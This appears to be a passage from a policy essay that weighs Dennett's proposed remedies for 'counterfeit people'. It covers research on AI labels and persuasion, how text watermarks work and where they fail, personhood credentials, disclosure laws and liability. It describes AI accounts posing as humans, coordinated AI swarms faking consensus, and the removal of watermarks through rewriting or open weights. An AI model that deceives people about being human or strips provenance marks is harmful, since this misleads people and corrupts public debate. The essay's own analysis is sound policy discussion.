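In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

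The word "expert" might have cancelled out any distrust of AI, and people might react differently in a conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 participants each discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers randomly described the model as an AI or as a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a humanlike tone. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, and neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference. The model was arguing for the truth, so a label might do more to protect people from an AI that lies.

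These results are a serious problem for Dennett's first remedy. If an argument works just as well with a label, disclosure does little to reduce the danger of political manipulation. Banning all humanlike AI would not help much either, since the models in the second experiment were as persuasive without the humanlike tone. A law aimed at this danger would have to limit what AI systems may argue for, or who may use them to persuade people. Such a law would have little to do with counterfeiting and would be much harder to reconcile with free speech.

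Both experiments tested only arguments, but people also persuade one another with testimony. When a Reddit account posts as a rape victim and draws a political conclusion from the experience, a reader's only reason to accept the conclusion may be that a victim holds it. An AI label would remove that reason, so the Zurich accounts may have gained more from their disguise than the studies of labels suggest.

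### Comfort, trust and crowds

The disguise matters more when people want comfort. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received supportive replies written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the replies. Those participants found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. People seem to value someone taking the trouble to care about them, and an AI can give that impression only by pretending to be a person.

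So a label gives a lonely person some protection against a false friend, but it may not be enough. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI built to imitate humans and lists several worries that apply even when people know they are talking to an AI. Users may come to depend on these systems emotionally or rely too much on their answers. Systems that express feelings they can't have may also make real expressions of feeling mean less. Dennett's remedy would still allow a companion app to have all these effects, as long as it said at the top of the screen that it was an AI.

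The evidence on trust between people is closer to what Dennett predicted. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how far they trusted Airbnb hosts from their written profiles. When participants thought AI had written all the profiles, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they thought humans had written them all. When they thought the set was mixed, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected were AI-written. The hosts were supposed to be real people who had only used AI to help with the writing, so the result may not carry over to wholly fake people. But it suggests that trust falls because people are unsure who is using AI, and that people who write their own words can also lose trust if they happen to sound like a machine. Labels would help if nearly everyone used them, but if only honest people did, they would be distrusted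 while the fakes still passed as human.

A disguise also lets one person look like a crowd. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI accounts that keep stable identities, join real communities and coordinate with one another. Each account could write differently and adapt to the replies it gets, so a campaign run by one operator would look like many people independently reaching the same view. The paper is a forecast and doesn't measure the effects of actual swarms. But the mechanism is plausible, because people treat the number of others who hold a view as evidence for it.

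Labels would make a great difference here, because readers would learn nothing about public opinion from ten thousand accounts that all admitted to being AI, however good their arguments were. This is the part of Dennett's political worry that best fits the comparison with money, since forged citizens inflate the apparent support for a policy just as forged notes inflate the supply of currency.

### Does democracy need informed consent?

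Schliesser thinks Dennett's premise about informed consent confuses an ideal with how real democracies work. No large society with specialised sciences could meet the ideal, and people have abused it to argue for taking the vote away from the ignorant. Real democracies rely on parties, the press, interest groups, academics and civil servants to make up for what voters don't know. He adds that the powerful have always controlled much of the public's attention, and that writers diagnosed the problem about a century ago.

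Alex SL replies that even if voters lack perfect information, democracy can still require a minimum of it, and that people who have been deliberately misinformed will regularly vote against their own interests. This is a good reply, and Schliesser could accept much of it, since he wants an educated public and laws against the risk. But Alex SL doesn't say where the minimum lies, or whether counterfeit people would push voters below it.

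A better reply grants Schliesser's account of democracy. The institutions that make up for voters' ignorance need to know what actual people want, and counterfeit people can mislead them directly. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. One college student had used simple software to submit more than 7 million of them under made-up names.

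That case supports Sommers too, because it didn't require a language model. But the student's fakes could not have answered an official who wrote back with a question. A language model could, and it could also give every invented citizen a different story.

Some commenters on Schliesser's post were reassured that counterfeit people can't show up in person. One of them, LFC, wrote in 2023 that a counterfeit person who argues online about a local school won't appear at the school board meeting. Another commenter, Paul Davis, replied that many boards had moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic and that some people still wanted to attend that way. Griffin strengthens this reply, because members of the public often get only two or three minutes to speak. A board could require speakers to come in person, but that would exclude parents who can't get there.

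## Can marking, disclosure rules and liability do what Dennett wanted?

Dennett modelled his watermark on the EURion constellation, a group of five small rings that central banks have printed on their notes since the 1990s. On a $20 note, the rings are the zeros in a scatter of tiny yellow 20s. The computer scientist Markus Kuhn worked out the pattern in 2002, after a colour photocopier would not copy banknotes, and named it for its resemblance to Orion. A copier with a detector stops when it finds rings at the right distances from one another.

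The system needs cooperation only from the central banks, which print the rings on banknotes, and the manufacturers of copiers and scanners, which build in the detector. It doesn't depend on the consent of the person using the machine. A forger with a printing press can ignore the rings, but casual forgers can no longer use an office copier or scanner.

Central banks put the rings on genuine notes, but Dennett wanted the mark on the fake, and anyone who means to deceive would rather leave it out. The more consistently other AI is marked, the more convincing an unmarked fake becomes, because people who are used to seeing labels on AI will take an unlabelled message for a human one. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. When they attached warnings to some false news headlines, people became more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning.

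### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed a simple way to mark the text. Before each choice, the software uses the preceding word and a secret key to split the vocabulary into two random halves, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. Because the split changes with each word, no word is favoured throughout and a reader notices nothing. A detector with the key can recreate every split and count how many words came from the favoured half.

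Someone who doesn't know the key will pick favoured words about half the time. A 200-word passage would then contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the detector counts 130, the score is (130 − 100)/√50, about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high, so this is strong evidence of a watermark.

A 20-word message with the same share of favoured words has 13 of them. Its score is only (13 − 10)/√5, about 1.3, and unmarked text scores at least that high about one time in eight. A platform that flagged comments of this length at that score would wrongly flag about 130,000 of every million that humans wrote.

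Anthropic now marks text from its Claude models with a related method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when more than one word would fit, such as "overcast" or "grey" for a cold day, the choice depends on the key and the last few words instead of a random number. Factual passages and computer code carry less of the mark because they more often have only one right word.

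### What the marks miss

The marks are now widespread but hard to check. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, by December 2026 the watermark covered the company's current models wherever it offers them, but the detector was still in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. Phones therefore can't yet use the detector to interrupt a message with the warning Dennett wanted. One detector wouldn't be enough anyway, because each company has its own key and may use its own method.

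A watermark also can't show whether an AI is posing as a person, which is what Dennett wanted to outlaw. If a woman writes to her landlord in Spanish and has Claude translate the letter, the English version carries the watermark even though the ideas are all hers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that even proofreading might trigger detection. Two days later, Anthropic said that light corrections usually leave too little for the detector to find. Either way, a law that treated every marked text as a counterfeit would catch many honest people.

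Short messages are harder to watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, says that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts, and the code's threshold is 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most replies on social media are shorter than that. A platform could pool the messages from one account, since ten comments of 20 words contain as much evidence as one of 200. A person who receives a single text message can't do this.

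Heavy rewriting can remove a text watermark, and some models may never add one. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can run the model on their own computers and control the software that chooses the words. A law that requires the original developer to include a watermark can't easily make every later user keep it. Many developers also haven't signed the EU's voluntary code. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not xAI, Tavus or the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot.

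Live speech needs a mark that people can hear. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) proposes passing AI voices through a ring modulator, the effect that once gave film robots their metallic voices. Listeners could recognise the machine within a second, without a detector. This would work well for a company's booking line, but a fraudster using a model like Griffin would leave the effect out.

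### Marking the humans instead

A scheme closer to how money works would mark real people rather than AI. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose that a trusted body, such as a tax office, give each person at most one digital credential. When someone opens an account, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person. The site can refuse that person a second account, but it can't trace what they do elsewhere, even if it pools its records with the issuer.

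Honest people would want this mark, and an account without it would invite suspicion. The scheme could also help against invented crowds. If the Federal Communications Commission had accepted one comment per credential, the student who flooded its net neutrality consultation could have submitted only one.

The credential shows that a human holds the account, but that person may let an AI write every message or rent the account to someone else. It also would not have prevented the fraud at Arup, because the employee needed to know whether the caller was the finance chief, and the credential is designed to hide its holder's identity.

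Adler and colleagues assume that AI can't pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. Both assumptions held in 2024, but the second is less safe now, so a credential would need cryptography that its issuers could replace quickly.

Schliesser fears that people will overreact to fake persons and build a surveillance society to keep them out, which would itself undermine trust. Adler and colleagues share part of this fear, warning that institutions without a better tool may link everyone's legal identity to a full record of what they do online. They point to a Chinese proposal for a national internet ID, which took effect in 2025 as a voluntary scheme.

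Their design would prevent such a record, so Schliesser's objection applies more to ordinary identity checks than to personhood credentials. But a government could choose identity checks anyway and defend them as protection against bots. Even a credential that left no record would cause harm if websites required it for everything, because a refugee without papers, or a dissident who distrusts the issuer, could not speak online.

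### What the law now requires

In the EU, Dennett's demand for disclosure is now largely law. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI by their first contact with it, unless that is obvious. Uuk reports that the Commission applies the rule to AI agents intended to interact with people. Developers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect that they are AI-generated, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must label it.

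The duty to label text is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency rules. According to the law firm Cobalt, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. About 190 organisations had signed the code of practice by the end of July. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission requires companies that don't follow it to prove that their own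 methods are adequate.

California has several relevant laws. Its 2018 bot law applies only to people who use a bot deceptively to sell something or influence a vote. It probably would not have covered the secret Reddit accounts run from Zurich, since they were selling nothing and no election was involved. A newer law on companion chatbots requires a clear notice that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person might take it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must also give a reminder at least every three hours during a long conversation.

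China requires visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when they find one, and people who post AI content must declare it.

| Law | Who must disclose or mark | In force since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers of chatbots and generative AI; users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
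| California bot law | Anyone who uses a bot deceptively to sell or to influence a vote | July 2019 | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |
| California companion chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | January 2026 | No fixed cap; injured users can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of widely used image, video and audio generators | August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
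| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users who post AI content | September 2025 | None of their own; other laws set the penalties |

Based on figures from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. That is serious, but far from the "horrific penalties" Dennett wanted. None of the five laws sets a prison term for hiding that an AI is an AI.

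China comes closest to Dennett's demand that nobody tamper with watermarks. Its measures forbid people to maliciously delete, forge or hide the labels, or to supply tools for doing so. California comes closest to his plan for devices that warn their owners. From January 2027, its large platforms must show users the data on a file's origin, and from 2028 new cameras must let photographers sign their pictures as genuine. The camera rule is closer to how banknotes work than Dennett's own proposal is, because it marks real things rather than fake ones.

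The United States has no general federal law of this kind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus received Dennett's manuscript the night before he testified to the Senate in May 2023. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, Marcus (2026) calls for a ban on presenting machine output as human and on deepfakes of living people without their consent, with exceptions for cases like obvious parody.

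### Should lifelike AI be illegal even with a label?

Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* takes the wider reading of Dennett's ban. It argues that letting AI appear human has no benefit, and predicts that companies will exploit the confusion by demanding "AI rights" that would entrench their own power. The consumer group Public Citizen also blames businesses for deliberately making chatbots as humanlike as possible. It calls these chatbots "counterfeit people", Dennett's phrase, and warns that they can exploit users' trust and emotions.

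A ban on lifelike design has a practical advantage over labelling, because anyone who records a labelled avatar can crop out the label, but a cartoon face would still look artificial in the recording. Such a ban would also cover companion apps that admit to being AI but still make their users dependent on them. China has started to regulate that harm directly. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions Because Not Enough Babies* (Dupré, 2026) describes its rules against emotional dependence on chatbots.

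But lifelike AI does have benefits. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease can use AI to talk in a copy of their old voice, and having to use a robotic voice instead would be a real loss. A ban would need an exception for such cases, and officials would then have to decide which other uses deserve one.

Crooked Timber's *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns* (2023) proposes that language models stop calling themselves "I", since text has no face or voice to make less lifelike. Marcus wants the same rule. A regulator could check compliance in minutes, unlike with a ban on "humanlike" writing. But the rule would probably achieve little. A chatbot that writes "this assistant is so sorry about your mother" is still offering sympathy it may not have. Removing the pronoun is also unlikely to make political arguments much less persuasive, given Boissin and colleagues' results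 on humanlike tone.

Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that banning chatbots would damage innovation and free speech. Huddleston opposes much broader bans, but the point about speech applies here too. A ban on lifelike AI could outlaw an interactive novel whose narrator says "I", even though it deceives nobody.

### Who should pay?

Strict liability is the least exotic of Dennett's demands, since, as Schliesser points out, it is already common in the law on defective products.

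Suppose a company earns $2 million a year from a lifelike voice service. It screens its customers as carefully as anyone could, but fraudsters still use the service to steal $3 million. Under negligence law, the company owes the victims nothing because it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it owes them $3 million, so it must find a better safeguard or close the service. If it buys insurance, the insurer has a reason to inspect the company's safeguards and charge more when they are poor.

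This works only if insurers can estimate the losses. If they can't, they may refuse to cover AI at all, and only the largest companies could afford to carry the risk themselves. Dennett's remedy would then concentrate AI in the hands of the powerful companies he feared.

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a pensioner tricked into sending savings to an AI posing as a grandson would have no claim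 under it.

American proposals go further on this point. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective products and would count financial loss and emotional distress as harm. Courts have also begun to apply existing law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenage user's suicide proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. The app had displayed notices that its characters weren't real, but this disclosure didn't prevent the harm.

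None of this addresses the harm Dennett cared about most. If counterfeit people make everyone a little more suspicious, each person loses something, but nobody can show a court how much or which company is responsible. The nearest legal idea is public nuisance, which lets governments sue over interference with a right the whole public shares, such as clean air. American states used it against opioid companies with mixed results, and recognizing a right to trust strangers would stretch the idea much further.

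Governments protect money with criminal law rather than relying on private lawsuits, and a prosecutor can charge a forger without finding anyone who trusts the dollar less. Fines and criminal law are therefore a better fit than liability for the harm that counterfeit people do to general trust.

### Would prison work?

The argument for prison is that fines may not deter companies that are unlikely to be caught. If a company gains $1 million from a counterfeit person and has a 1% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $100 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. A small company couldn't pay that, and a large company's shareholders would bear the loss, whereas executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

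Fraudsters working anonymously from abroad are the hardest to catch, and a life sentence they never expect to serve won't deter them much. The hanging of forgers in England gives little reason to think it would. Executives and engineers at well-known companies are easy to find, so the threat would most affect the people already most likely to obey.

The threat of life in prison for making a product that passes as human might also make engineers too cautious. They would avoid anything that comes close to passing, including voices for people who can't speak. Society would lose those products without gaining much protection from fraud.

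Dennett wanted liability to extend even to what he called the products of AI companies' products. For example, a developer might release a general language model, which a programmer then uses to write software for making phone calls. A third person buys the software and uses it to impersonate bank staff. Dennett would hold the developer responsible, even though it neither wrote the calling software nor impersonated anyone.

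Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, identify one feature of generative AI that favours strict liability and another that counts against it. Its inner workings are hard to interpret, so a victim may never be able to prove what the developer did wrong. But it is also general-purpose, and a developer that can't foresee what people will build with its model can't price the risk or prevent it.

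A fairer rule would make responsibility depend on who creates the disguise. A fraudster who tells a model to pose as a bank clerk would face prison, as would a company that knowingly sells a service for doing so. A developer that only supplied the general model would pay damages if it left out the required marks or ignored misuse it knew about. This rule would put less pressure on developers than Dennett wanted, and some victims would find nobody able to compensate them. A compulsory fund, paid for by the industry, could cover some of these losses without treating every engineer as a criminal.
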